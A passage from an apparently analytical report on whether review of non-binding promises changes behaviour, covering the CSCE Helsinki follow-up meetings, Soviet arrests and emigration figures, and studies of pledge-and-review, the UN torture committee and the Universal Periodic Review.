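The Soviet delegation accepted a draft by the neutral and non-aligned states as a compromise in August 1988, after Reagan and Gorbachev had met in Moscow. Romania held out until 15 January 1989, when it let the document pass but declared that it assumed no commitment to carry out the provisions it had objected to. The Canadian ambassador answered that every provision was equally binding on every state.

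At Belgrade, the delegates could agree only that their views differed. The delegates at Vienna recorded criticism of "continuing serious deficiencies" in implementation in the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting 1986* (1989), but did not say whose. They promised to respect citizens' right to promote human rights, alone or with others. They also agreed to publish the Final Act and the later documents and make them available in public libraries, so that citizens could read what their governments had promised.

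The dates in the table come from the OSCE's *Review Conferences*. For Belgrade, the interval runs from the signing of the Final Act.

| Meeting | Dates | Length | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 4 October 1977 to 9 March 1978 | 5 months | 26 months | Brief statement of disagreement; date for Madrid; three expert meetings |
| Madrid | 11 November 1980 to 9 September 1983 | 34 months, with long recesses | 32 months | 38-page document; Stockholm security conference; six other meetings; date for Vienna |
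| Vienna | 4 November 1986 to 19 January 1989 | 26 months | 38 months | New human-rights promises and a procedure for raising cases; arms talks; ten specialised meetings; date for Helsinki in 1992 |

The reviews were less frequent than the intervals between meetings suggest, because delegates spent most of their time in Madrid and Vienna negotiating. Nearly six years passed between the end of Madrid's scheduled review and the start of Vienna's. The patient state in the earlier model would have needed a review within 45 months, even if each review was certain to expose a breach. But delegates continued to criticise one another during the gap, in the Madrid plenaries and at the expert meetings that followed.

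### How the rules worked together

The basic rules predated the Final Act. Foreign ministers had adopted them in July 1973 in what the OSCE's *Stage I of the CSCE* calls the Blue Book, and the Final Act's follow-up chapter carried them over. Decisions needed consensus, so a single objection could block them. States took turns in the chair, and every working group was open to all of them. Formally, the 35 states negotiated as equals, not as two alliances, but in practice NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each co-ordinated their members' positions.

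Consensus made it harder for governments to disown the promises, since each had accepted them freely. It also limited promises to what the most reluctant state would accept and gave small states unusual power. Malta held up the Madrid agreement in 1983 by demanding a meeting on Mediterranean security. It gave in only when it learned that the others would go ahead without it.

A state could veto criticism in the concluding document but not in other delegations' speeches, so Goldberg could read out a name without Soviet consent. The agenda did need consensus, which is why the Soviet Union fought so hard over the number of weeks for review. After the Cold War, the signatories made an exception to the veto. Zannier explains that under "consensus minus one" they could act without the consent of a state responsible for massive violations of the basic principles, and they applied this rule to the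 Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

The rule that delegates review the record before discussing new proposals made it harder for countries to use those proposals to avoid discussing their record. The rule depended partly on restraint, because delegates could still introduce proposals early. In Vienna, the Eastern countries announced several major initiatives in the opening week, while many NATO and neutral countries held theirs back until after Christmas.

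Setting the date of the next meeting before closing the current one protected the process as a whole. Until 1990, according to the Helsinki Commission, the process continued only because the states agreed at each meeting to hold another. Once a date was set, a government that wanted to end the reviews would have had to refuse openly to attend. Under the Yellow Book, no state could end a meeting early simply by blocking the concluding document, but a meeting without a closing date could go on for years. The Stockholm conference was due to close on 19 September 1986, and its delegates settled the hardest points that weekend after stopping the clock. "Nothing helps so much as a date when you have to deliver your homework," said Klaus Citron, who led the West German delegation.

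Between the main meetings, smaller ones each dealt with a single subject. A six-week meeting on human rights in Ottawa in 1985 and a cultural forum in Budapest that autumn both ended without an agreed document. In Bern in 1986, 34 states accepted a text on human contacts, but the United States blocked it as too weak. Some of the work at these meetings was still useful later. For example, the proposals that Western delegates developed in Ottawa reappeared in Vienna.

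The Stockholm conference went furthest, because it introduced verification. States had to give 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection on the ground or from the air. The host could not refuse, although it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. It had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36. American inspectors first used the procedure in 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and found that the exercise's purpose matched the Soviet notice.

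No inspectors checked whether governments kept their human-rights promises, so other states depended heavily on people like the Moscow monitors for evidence that the accused government did not control. The US Helsinki Commission helped bring these monitors' findings to policy-makers, and its members and staff also sat on the American delegation. The Commission's staff director, R. Spencer Oliver, was a deputy head of the delegation in Madrid and gave one of the toughest speeches on Principle VII.

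Private groups made it harder for governments to treat the meetings as routine diplomacy. In August 1980 the leaders of the US delegation met more than 100 organisations, which questioned and sometimes lectured them about what to do in Madrid. Thirty public members from ethnic, religious and human-rights groups then joined the delegation. Outside the hall, fifty American and European organisations held press conferences, concerts and demonstrations, with more than 1,500 accredited journalists in the city. This was the boomerang pattern that Keck and Sikkink described. The pressure also suited American politicians in an election year. The Soviet press had already accused the US delegation in Belgrade of playing to its home audience.

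### Raising cases between meetings

Even with expert meetings, a prisoner might have to wait years for the next review. In Vienna the signatories therefore agreed on a procedure that any of them could start at any time. The CSCE's concluding document sets out four steps:

1. A state asks another for information about a human-rights question or makes a complaint, and the other state responds.
2. If a state asks for a meeting, the two governments hold one to examine the situation or individual case and try to resolve it. They agree on the date and place between them.
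3. Any state may bring the case to the attention of all the others through diplomatic channels.
4. Any state may report the case, and how the other government answered, at the next main follow-up meeting or at a special conference on human rights.

The first two steps required the accused government to co-operate, and the text set no deadline for its reply. But a complaining state could take the last two steps alone, so it could still report a refusal to answer. Governments that had promised to respond to questions also found it harder to dismiss them as interference.

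The special conference met for about four weeks at a time, in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. The longest gap between sessions was a little over 14 months. The states were to use the sessions to review the human-rights record and how well the new procedure was working. In 1990 the leaders agreed to hold the main follow-up meetings every two years and to limit each to three months.

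At the 1991 session the states adopted the Moscow Mechanism, which allows a state to ask another to invite a mission of independent experts. If the other government refuses or does not act within ten days, the requesting state can have up to three rapporteurs appointed to investigate, provided that five other states support it. A state that believes the threat to human rights is particularly serious can skip the request if nine others support it. Neither procedure requires the target state's consent, but its government can still keep the rapporteurs out of the country, in which case they have to work from documents and from witnesses they can reach elsewhere.

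## What the Helsinki meetings changed: the historical evidence

By January 1989 the signatories had promised much more than they had in 1975, and their delegates were used to criticising one another in public. It is harder to establish whether this made anyone freer. The Final Act easily passes the citation test, and it passes the reporting test mostly because outsiders did the reporting. The record on conduct is poor until about 1987, when Soviet policy changed very quickly, and historians still disagree about how much the meetings contributed to that change.

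### Who cited the text and who reported on it

In October 1975 the KGB told the Communist Party's Central Committee that protests had declined. The National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research centre that has published many of the KGB's reports, says that protests had picked up again by the end of the year and that dissidents were using the Final Act as their main means of attracting foreign pressure. Other protest groups announced their formation at the Moscow monitors' press conferences, including one that investigated the use of psychiatry against political opponents. In Czechoslovakia, a citizens' initiative called Charter 77 began in January 1977, with the playwright Václav Havel among its spokesmen. Its supporters pointed out that life in the country contradicted both its laws and the commitments its government had signed at Helsinki.

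These groups needed only the text, but Helsinki Watch, a private American organisation that later grew into Human Rights Watch, owed more to the meetings. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) recounts that Arthur Goldberg came back from Belgrade convinced that the United States needed a private counterpart to the Moscow group. He helped to get a grant for it from the Ford Foundation of $400,000 over two years, which everyone assumed would last until the end of the Madrid meeting. The staff were to write reports on abuses in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the United States and release them when the meeting opened. But the meeting lasted for years, so Helsinki Watch kept an office in Madrid after most journalists and other groups had left, and the organisation became permanent.

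In 1981 Jeri Laber, the director of Helsinki Watch, stopped in Madrid after a 25-day trip through Eastern Europe. The head of the US delegation arranged a lunch with 14 ambassadors from NATO and neutral countries. Laber was surprised that much of what she told them was new to them, and she left believing they would speak up more forcefully. That was only her impression, but some neutral delegations did later name victims at the Vienna meeting.

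Campaigners in the West also cited the text against their own governments. *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* (Badalassi and Snyder) mentions that the NAACP, the largest American civil-rights group, used US participation in the CSCE to press the US government for action at home.

The Soviet government was less forthcoming about its own record. Its officials at first claimed that the country needed to do nothing more to comply with the human-rights provisions. So others did most of the reporting, including Western embassies, the US Helsinki Commission and the monitors.

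### Arrests

In December 1975 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the country had 860 political prisoners. Between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment", which meant calling them in for a warning and keeping a file on them. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), Andropov concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents despite the foreign attention.

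Arrests of Soviet dissidents were unusually low in 1975 and 1976 because the KGB was worried about harming détente, the easing of tension with the West, and about the reaction of Western European Communist parties, which had begun to criticise Soviet repression. In January 1977 the party leadership approved measures against Orlov and three others. Arrests rose significantly in 1979 and kept rising until 1983, and sentences became harsher.

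We would expect nearly the opposite pattern if the review meetings had restrained the KGB. The quiet years came before the first meeting, and the worst year was the one in which the Madrid meeting ended. A Moscow court convicted Orlov in May 1978, two months after the Belgrade meeting closed, and sentenced him to seven years in labour camps and five in internal exile. The authorities may have wanted to avoid holding the trial during the meeting, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and a delay would only have lengthened Orlov's wait in custody.

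The Final Act may even have contributed to the arrests. The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Reaction to Dissent* (1977) listed three developments that had alarmed the Soviet authorities: dissidents had rallied around the third basket, West European Communists had become more critical, and food shortages had led to some mass protests. Dissidents who signed reports about a police state were also easy to find. Laber later discouraged Hungarian dissidents from formally setting up a Helsinki group because she feared for their safety.

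The police eventually arrested or exiled every founding member of the Moscow group. The remaining members disbanded it on 6 September 1982, while the Madrid meeting was in recess and a 75-year-old member, Sofia Kalistratova, faced charges. Two months later, Helsinki Watch and seven other national committees announced in Madrid that they had formed an international federation. The Western campaign was growing while the people it was meant to protect were in prison or abroad. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity.

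Martial law in Poland drove the independent trade union Solidarity underground during the Madrid meeting. After the arrest of Zbigniew Romaszewski, the head of the Polish Helsinki Committee, someone smuggled out a note asking that the American visitor from Helsinki Watch help save him and his wife.

Some prisoners probably benefited from the publicity. A Yugoslav dissident wrote to Helsinki Watch in 1985 that it had saved others from very long sentences, and Snyder reports that East European activists often credited the group with their release or survival. But she writes that its staff worked for years to free imprisoned monitors "largely without success".

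### Emigration

Emigration is the most useful measure of Soviet conduct because the Soviet government could not hide the numbers. The Final Act committed the signatories to deal with applications from divided families in a "positive and humanitarian spirit". Nearly all the Soviet citizens who left to join family were Jews, who needed an invitation from Israel, or Germans, who needed one from West Germany. Western organisations counted the emigrants from both groups.

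The German figures in the table and most of the Jewish ones come from Salitan's *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union* (1989). The Jewish figure for 1977 comes from *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, and those for 1988 and 1989 come from *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*, both by JTA, a Jewish news agency. The rounded figures for 1976 and 1978 add together the emigrants to Israel and the United States in Tolts's *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2021).

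| Year | Jewish emigrants | German emigrants | Follow-up meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 14,300 | 9,704 | |
| 1977 | 16,736 | 9,274 | Belgrade opens in October |
| 1978 | about 28,900 | 8,455 | Belgrade closes in March |
| 1979 | 51,320 | 7,226 | |
| 1980 | 21,471 | 6,954 | Madrid opens in November |
| 1981 | 9,447 | 3,773 | Madrid |
| 1982 | 2,688 | 2,071 | Madrid |
| 1983 | 1,314 | 1,447 | Madrid closes in September |
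| 1984 | 896 | 913 | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | 460 | |
| 1986 | 914 | 753 | Vienna opens in November |
| 1987 | 8,155 | 14,488 | Vienna |
| 1988 | 18,965 | 30,136 by September | Vienna |
| 1989 | 71,196 | no figure | Vienna closes in January |

Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union had tripled by 1979, but this is weak evidence that the Belgrade meeting worked. German emigration fell in each of the same years, although the same promise covered both groups and the same delegates reviewed it. The rise in Jewish emigration also did not last beyond 1979.

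Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell by 94 per cent between 1980 and 1983, despite three years of criticism at the Madrid meeting. The meeting did not cause the collapse. A research bureau cited in JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* believed that the Soviet leadership had decided in the summer of 1979 to cut the numbers, before the invasion of Afghanistan and more than a year before the meeting. Even after the Soviet government accepted the six-month limit for deciding family applications, which it could have met by refusing people faster, emigration stayed near a thousand people a year for three more years.

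Western organisations published the totals every year, so lack of information was not the problem. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of exposure was close to 1. The Soviet leaders apparently thought the damage to their reputation was worth accepting.

Salitan attributes the rise and the fall to domestic policy. In the 1970s the departure of well-educated Jews opened jobs for other nationalities, who were competing for fewer and fewer good positions. By the 1980s the leadership was more worried about labour shortages. It also wanted to keep the Germans, nearly half of whom lived in Kazakhstan, as a European presence in Central Asia. Much of this is inference from the figures, since Soviet officials did not publish their reasons.

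In November 1986, the month the Vienna meeting opened, the Soviet government issued a decree that tightened the emigration rules, according to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. Yet Jewish emigration rose almost ninefold in 1987. About 77 per cent of those who left that year were "refuseniks", people whose earlier applications the authorities had turned down. In Salitan's account, Gorbachev wanted to be rid of an angry and well-organised group so that he could get on with his reforms, and keeping the promises in the Final Act would also please liberals at home and critics abroad. Those promises were thus one of several reasons for a change he wanted anyway.

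After that, the emigration figures are a poor guide to compliance. Emigration reached 201,300 in 1990, but Heitman, in *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads*, attributes the rush partly to economic disorder and Jews' fear of being made scapegoats for it.

### The historians' dispute

The best-known case for a large effect is *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Thomas. Thomas argues that the human-rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe by changing what East and West negotiated about and giving opposition groups a common platform. He interviewed dozens of officials and activists from both East and West.

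Snyder (2011), in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, puts more weight on the network of activists and sympathetic politicians that formed around the text. She argues that it persuaded both Western and Eastern governments to adopt policies that helped end the Cold War. Her 2009 paper on Helsinki Watch draws on the organisation's files, the papers of members of the US Helsinki Commission, and interviews with people such as Laber and Natan Shcharansky.

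Sources like these are good evidence of what the campaigners did and how Western diplomats responded, but weaker evidence of why the Soviet leaders acted, because campaigners who lobbied for a change are likely to think they helped cause it. The KGB and party papers published so far show that the leaders took the monitors seriously, but responded between 1977 and 1983 by locking them up. Most of the KGB's files on dissidents remain closed.

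Arie Bloed, a lawyer who himself helped set up the Dutch Helsinki committee, finds Snyder's argument broadly convincing in his review of her book *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (Bloed 2023), but he thinks she sometimes overestimates the groups' role under Gorbachev. Snyder treats the Soviet offer to host a human-rights conference in Moscow as partly a result of the groups' influence. Bloed replies that the Soviets invited Helsinki Watch to Moscow to win Western support for the offer. He also cites a passage where Snyder herself says the new leaders had decided that their country could not develop without a different human-rights policy.

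The Helsinki process may have helped them reach that decision. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official in 1975 and later Gorbachev's foreign-policy adviser, wrote in his diary that Andropov's figures astonished him. But he had learned them from the KGB two years before delegates met in Belgrade, when Andropov, its chief, was answering criticism from French and Italian Communists.

Badalassi and Snyder list the other usual explanations for the end of the Cold War: Reagan's arms build-up, Gorbachev's reforms, the failing economies of the Eastern bloc, the dissidents, and the attraction of Western culture. They consider the commitment to hold further meetings essential to the CSCE's influence in the last years of the Cold War, because it kept social questions in front of diplomats for more than a decade. In *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union*, Fon Zaal'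 (2014) also counts the Helsinki process as one factor among many.

The meetings changed the behaviour of Western governments, which by the mid-1980s were raising individual cases that most of them had avoided in Belgrade. The Final Act also helped dissidents in several countries to find one another, and some of them were in government by 1990. In February 1990 Havel, by then president of Czechoslovakia, told Helsinki Watch that "perhaps" without its help "our revolution would not be". There is much less evidence that the meetings caused the Soviet reforms. They probably made the reforms somewhat faster and more specific once a leader wanted them, because he had a list of promises to fulfil and foreign governments would notice whether he kept them.

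The Soviet leaders did not foresee this. According to the publisher's summary of von Saal's *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, they were sure of their success in 1975 and underestimated the human-rights text. The Helsinki Commission's staff cautiously concluded that, since nobody foresaw the results in Europe, it is uncertain whether anyone could produce them elsewhere by design. A government or company that knows what happened after the Final Act will probably read the counterpart of the human-rights text in its own agreement more carefully.

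### What review added to a binding treaty

The Soviet Union had made many of the same promises in legally binding form by ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966 that took effect in 1976. The Covenant recognises everyone's right to leave any country, whereas the Final Act, as Salitan points out, establishes no general right to emigrate. Both were in place when Jewish emigration fell below 900, so on this point neither binding law nor diplomatic review had a meaningful effect.

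Campaigners used the Helsinki agreement more than the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Monitoring groups in Moscow and New York named themselves after Helsinki, not the Covenant. The follow-up meetings also gave campaigners a date and a place to send their reports.

However, the Covenant also had a form of review, in which governments that had ratified it sent reports to a committee of independent experts. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of review, which probably differed most in who did the reviewing. The experts could ask awkward questions, but they had no trade or arms agreements to offer. The United States, the most persistent critic in Belgrade and Madrid, could not easily press Moscow to honour the Covenant because the United States did not ratify it until 1992.

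The Final Act and the Covenant also supported each other, which makes it harder to divide the credit between them. In Principle VII the signatories promised to fulfil their obligations under the Covenants, so delegates could raise a breach of the treaty at a follow-up meeting. The founders of Charter 77 relied on Helsinki and also on the Covenant, because their government had just published the Covenant as Czechoslovak law. In 1990, after Orlov had served seven years in the camps and spent four in America, the Russian republic's Supreme Court annulled his conviction. It found that he had criticised officials for "noncompliance with specific points of international agreements on human rights", which was not a crime.

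### Military notice and human rights

Governments were much better at keeping their promises to announce large manoeuvres, which were easy to check, than their promises about people. This suggests that review works when reviewers can easily tell whether a party has complied.

The Soviet leaders also wanted the military measures, though. Von Saal's study describes them as especially pleased with that part of the Final Act. They wanted the human-rights provisions much less. The promises that were easy to check were also the ones the Soviet Union was happy to keep, so the comparison doesn't show whether ease of checking or Soviet willingness explains the difference. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would point to willingness.

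The emigration figures show that easy checking was not enough to secure a human-rights promise that the Soviet leadership no longer wanted to keep. Emigration collapsed even though Western organisations could count emigrants about as reliably as NATO could count divisions.

The 1986 Stockholm agreement is better evidence for verification, because compulsory inspections on Soviet soil were a large concession. But the Soviet Union accepted them under Gorbachev, when it was also seeking arms agreements with the United States. We don't know whether Brezhnev's government would have admitted inspectors, since the 1975 text did not require it to.

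### Review or linkage?

Helsinki is difficult to treat as a test of review, mainly because Western governments rarely relied on review alone. They also used linkage, making progress on one issue depend on progress on another. Examples include Kissinger's dealings over arms control, the bargaining in Madrid over a security conference, and the demand for balanced progress in Vienna.

The United States also used linkage outside the meetings. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of a trade law passed in 1974, it denied its normal low tariffs to Communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president and Congress found that their policies had changed significantly. This comes close to enforcement as defined at the start, since a legislature with power over tariffs had attached a penalty to specific conduct. The amendment penalised much of the behaviour that the Final Act later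 addressed, but it did not enforce the Act, which had not yet been signed.

American supporters of the amendment believed that it had got tens of thousands of people out. JTA found that emigration rose and fell with the state of relations between Washington and Moscow, dropping sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and recovering before the Washington summit of December 1987. Salitan disagreed, pointing out that Jewish emigration accelerated in the late 1970s while relations with the United States were getting worse, and that German emigration fell while relations with West Germany were improving. The summits of 1985 and 1986 produced no comparable increase. Her objections count against any simple link between emigration and diplomacy, but they do not rule out that trade mattered in particular years.

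Individual cases are clearer evidence of bargaining. The Soviet government released Orlov from Siberian exile and sent him to the United States in autumn 1986, a month before the Vienna meeting opened. His release was part of a deal over a spy scandal, made while the two sides were preparing for the Reykjavik summit. No follow-up meeting had freed him in nine years. But the Americans had to choose whose freedom to ask for, and by then Helsinki Watch had spent years showing Orlov's photograph to the public. Its report for the tenth anniversary of the Final Act printed a picture of him smiling in 1977 next to one of him looking weary in exile. Publicity at the reviews may well have decided which prisoners became valuable enough to bargain over.

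Some of the people facing repression also doubted that speeches would be enough. In 1981, while Václav Havel was in prison, his brother Ivan told Laber that publicity was important but that economic pressure might do more to influence the Czechoslovak government.

Linkage also depended on the meetings. Without a negotiation, the Soviet Union could not have traded human-rights promises for a security conference, and Western governments learned from the reviews which promises to ask for. Helsinki was therefore a test of review combined with bargaining over things the reviewed party wanted. It offers little evidence about review by governments that have nothing to withhold.

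### After 1990

The end of the Cold War gave the process most of what it had lacked: a secretariat, regular meetings, election observers and field missions. The CSCE became the OSCE in 1995. It negotiated further arms-control agreements and developed standards for free elections during the 1990s, when the Russian government was co-operative. But ordinary decisions still needed consensus.

By 2017 the Helsinki Commission reported that Russia under Vladimir Putin routinely refused consensus on important questions. Governments had increasingly left it to the OSCE's institutions to hold states to account, but hostile states could retaliate against those institutions through their budgets and senior appointments. Countries that had once pushed for frank debate had also become quieter, some because they feared criticism of their own records.

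Even the meetings were easy to stop. The OSCE held a yearly human-rights review in Warsaw, and the participating states had to agree on its agenda. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, and Russia blocked the 2021 meeting by refusing its consent. Since 2022 the country in the chair has instead called a conference on its own authority, where governments and private groups can still criticise one another but cannot make decisions on behalf of the OSCE. The Soviet Union had the same veto in Madrid but wanted its security conference, whereas Russia in the 2020s wanted nothing comparable from the OSCE.

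The procedures that avoid the veto have lasted better. In March 2022, 45 states used the Moscow Mechanism to have independent experts investigate violations in the war in Ukraine, and Russia could not prevent the report. The experts put evidence on the record, but Russia continued the war. "Consensus minus one" has not worked against a state with an ally, because that ally's objection can block a decision.

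On the Final Act's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, said that Russia and the West were not really talking to each other and did not want to, especially on the Russian side. In GZERO Media's *Can this Cold War agreement broker peace between Russia and the West?*, he argued that diplomats overestimate what a process can achieve before both sides have decided they would gain more from de-escalation than from continuing the conflict. Switzerland, which chairs the OSCE in 2026, needs Russia's agreement to restore the full Warsaw review because the organization still decides by consensus.

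## Experiments and statistical studies of review in other fields

Researchers in other fields can run experiments on review or follow many parties through it, which historians of Helsinki cannot do. Most of them studied governments, but one programme in the American chemical industry closely resembles the case of AI companies, because its members made safety promises with no penalty for breaking them.

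### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments choose their own targets for cutting greenhouse gases and report on their progress. The agreement is a treaty, but a government that misses its target faces no penalty. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this arrangement with 195 students in Germany.

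The students played in groups of five, with instructions that did not mention the climate. Each had 20 poker chips, five worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool ended up with 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, each extra chip cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so a pool of 100 chips eliminated the risk.

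Once the pool had passed 50, each €1 chip a player gave reduced that player's expected loss by €0.40 and paid back another €0.05, for a total return of €0.45. The group as a whole got €2.25. Each player therefore gained by holding back, although everyone was better off if all the players gave everything.

Before contributing, each player proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. The players then announced how much they intended to give. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The players contributed in two stages and could see one another's figures throughout. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). The grades did not affect the payouts.

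| Version | When players graded one another | Average proposed target | Median group contribution | Lowest and highest group | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Never | 79 chips | About 60 | 35 and 78 | None |
| Early review | After the pledges | 92 | About 60 | 54 and 85 | 2.1 |
| Midway review | Between the two contributions | 85 | About 60 | 30 and 92 | 3.3 |
| Late review | After the last contribution | 92 | Above 70 | 25 and 95 | 3.6 |

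Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Only late review made a sizeable difference to contributions, which were 19 per cent higher than without review. This cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. But each of these two versions had only ten groups, and a gap that large would occur about one time in nine even if review had no effect.

Late review came after the students had made their last decision, so it can only have worked because they expected the grades. They had little to fear beyond the grades themselves, since they were identified to one another only by letters of the alphabet and played the game for real only once. Governments and companies meet again, so a bad grade should matter more to them. But the students had perfect information about contributions that were easy to compare, and each had only four partners to rely on.

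Review in the game depended on trust. Review led players to propose higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and players who saw high pledges expected more from the others and gave more themselves. But some players pledged a lot and gave little. In the groups that failed to get past 50 chips, an average of 1.66 players gave five chips or fewer at the first stage, and the others then cut back. The successful groups had hardly any players who gave so little at that stage. Late review also did not help the worst group, which gave only 25 chips.

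Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review did harm. They recommended keeping it but adding other measures, because they thought it unwise to rely on grades alone to change the behaviour of those who hold back.

### The first full cycle of the Paris Agreement

Governments have since gone through a full round of actual review under the Paris Agreement. Each has to submit a new pledge every five years, and before each round they all take part in a "global stocktake" of progress. The first one ended in Dubai in December 2023. It assessed the world's collective progress, so no government had to answer for its own record the way the Soviet delegation did in Belgrade.

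The next pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. Fewer than a third of the parties had submitted one by the end of that September, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). About two-thirds had submitted one by October 2026, when the UN Environment Programme published its next annual comparison of pledges and goals.

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces that comparison, which estimates that the new pledges would cut emissions 11 to 15 per cent below the 2025 level by 2035 if governments carried them out in full. The UN agency's most ambitious remaining pathway, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, requires a 45 per cent cut. Governments can no longer keep warming within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Emissions rose from 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024 to 58.4 billion in 2025.

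The stocktake has not obviously improved the outlook. The UN's 2024 report projected warming of 2.6 to 2.8°C this century if governments kept their pledges. The projection fell to 2.3 to 2.5°C in 2025, but 0.1°C of that fall came from new methods, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL. In 2026 it was back at 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Policies already in place would lead to 2.8°C, while the agreed goal is well below 2°C. Governments have therefore pledged less than their goal requires and adopted policies that fall short of their pledges, as players in the laboratory pledged less than their target and gave less than they had pledged.

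Over a longer period the record looks better. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to a Reuters report in RenewEconomy. Since then solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and the UN agency sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. The agreement may have contributed to some of those policies. But the price of solar panels was already falling fast before 2015 because of subsidies and mass production.

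### Reports to the torture committee

Governments that join the UN Convention against Torture must report within a year and then at least every four years. A committee of independent experts questions their officials and publishes recommendations. The convention is legally binding, but the committee cannot punish anyone. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) tests whether the reviews reduced abuse in 154 member states from 1988 to 2014.

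Creamer and Simmons measured conduct with a score that combines evidence on torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, and that adjusts for observers having become stricter over the years. One unit is one standard deviation. Because governments that report might have improved anyway, they estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions, past record and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the countries whose history of reviews was hardest to predict from those characteristics.

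A single review had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, but each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score 0.235 higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while a new president was purging the military and police leadership. Creamer and Simmons call the improvement modest but important.

The estimate could still be wrong. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the result would lose statistical significance at the usual level if the reviewed countries had a hidden advantage of about 0.1 on the same scale, less than half of the estimated effect. A government's determination to stop torture is hard to measure and could easily account for an advantage of that size.

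Their evidence from Latin America suggests how review might have worked. They searched the leading newspapers of 15 countries and found that articles mentioning the convention or the committee were most common in the year of a review and still more common than usual the year after. Private organisations also sent the committee "shadow reports", which often contradicted the government's account. There were usually more than five of these for each government report, and in most years local groups wrote more of them than international groups did.

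Legislators used the recommendations too, though slowly. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Bachelet proposed a bill that September, but it never passed the lower house. Ten deputies tried again in 2014, citing the committee. A law passed in 2016, but without a clause that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits. Argentina took eight years to create a body to inspect its prisons, and did so after a visit from the committee's subcommittee.

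These campaigns depend on a free press and an opposition that can use the text, much as the Helsinki monitors depended on allies abroad. Autocracies reported about as often as democracies, but their reports were much less candid. Local groups were reluctant to send shadow reports where torture was systematic. By the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 members had never sent a first report, and another 37 were late with a subsequent one.

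In *The Proof is in the Process*, a later article on several treaties, Creamer and Simmons add three possible routes besides campaigning: officials may come to accept the rules, learn how to carry them out, or develop the law with the committee's help. Chayes and Chayes would expect the learning route.

### Who criticises whom

The Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, resembles a Helsinki follow-up meeting more than any other procedure in this section does. Governments rather than experts do the reviewing, and every UN member takes part. A government presents a report on its own human-rights record, and the others share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The government under review must say which recommendations it supports, and then has about four and a half years to act before its next review.

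*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. Governments were gentler with military allies, the main recipients of their aid and countries that voted as they did at the UN. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke used their time to congratulate it. France, the former colonial power and a donor, avoided the subject of torture.

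However, when partners did criticize, countries were more likely to accept the criticism. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on similar subjects that demanded a similar amount of change. If the critic's UN voting was one standard deviation closer to the reviewed country's, the country was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, or eight points for the most demanding ones. Countries were also five or six points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government that sold them weapons. The results for aid and military alliances were less consistent.

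Terman and Voeten's explanation is that governments expect attacks from their rivals and can dismiss them as politics. A friendly government has little to gain from embarrassing them, so its criticism is a sign that the relationship might suffer. If the same was true in Belgrade, Soviet diplomats could dismiss much of Arthur Goldberg's criticism, but not their own allies' refusal to back them.

When a government accepts a recommendation, it is only making another promise. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the recommendations that praised them or asked for very little, and 56 per cent of those that required a change in behaviour. UPR Info, the non-profit that collected the data, calculated that two and a half years later countries had fully or partly carried out 48 per cent of accepted recommendations and 19 per cent of the others. Governments may have accepted what they already planned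 to do, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would point out. Terman and Voeten did not test whether the reviews changed how governments treated people.

### Better elections, continued torture

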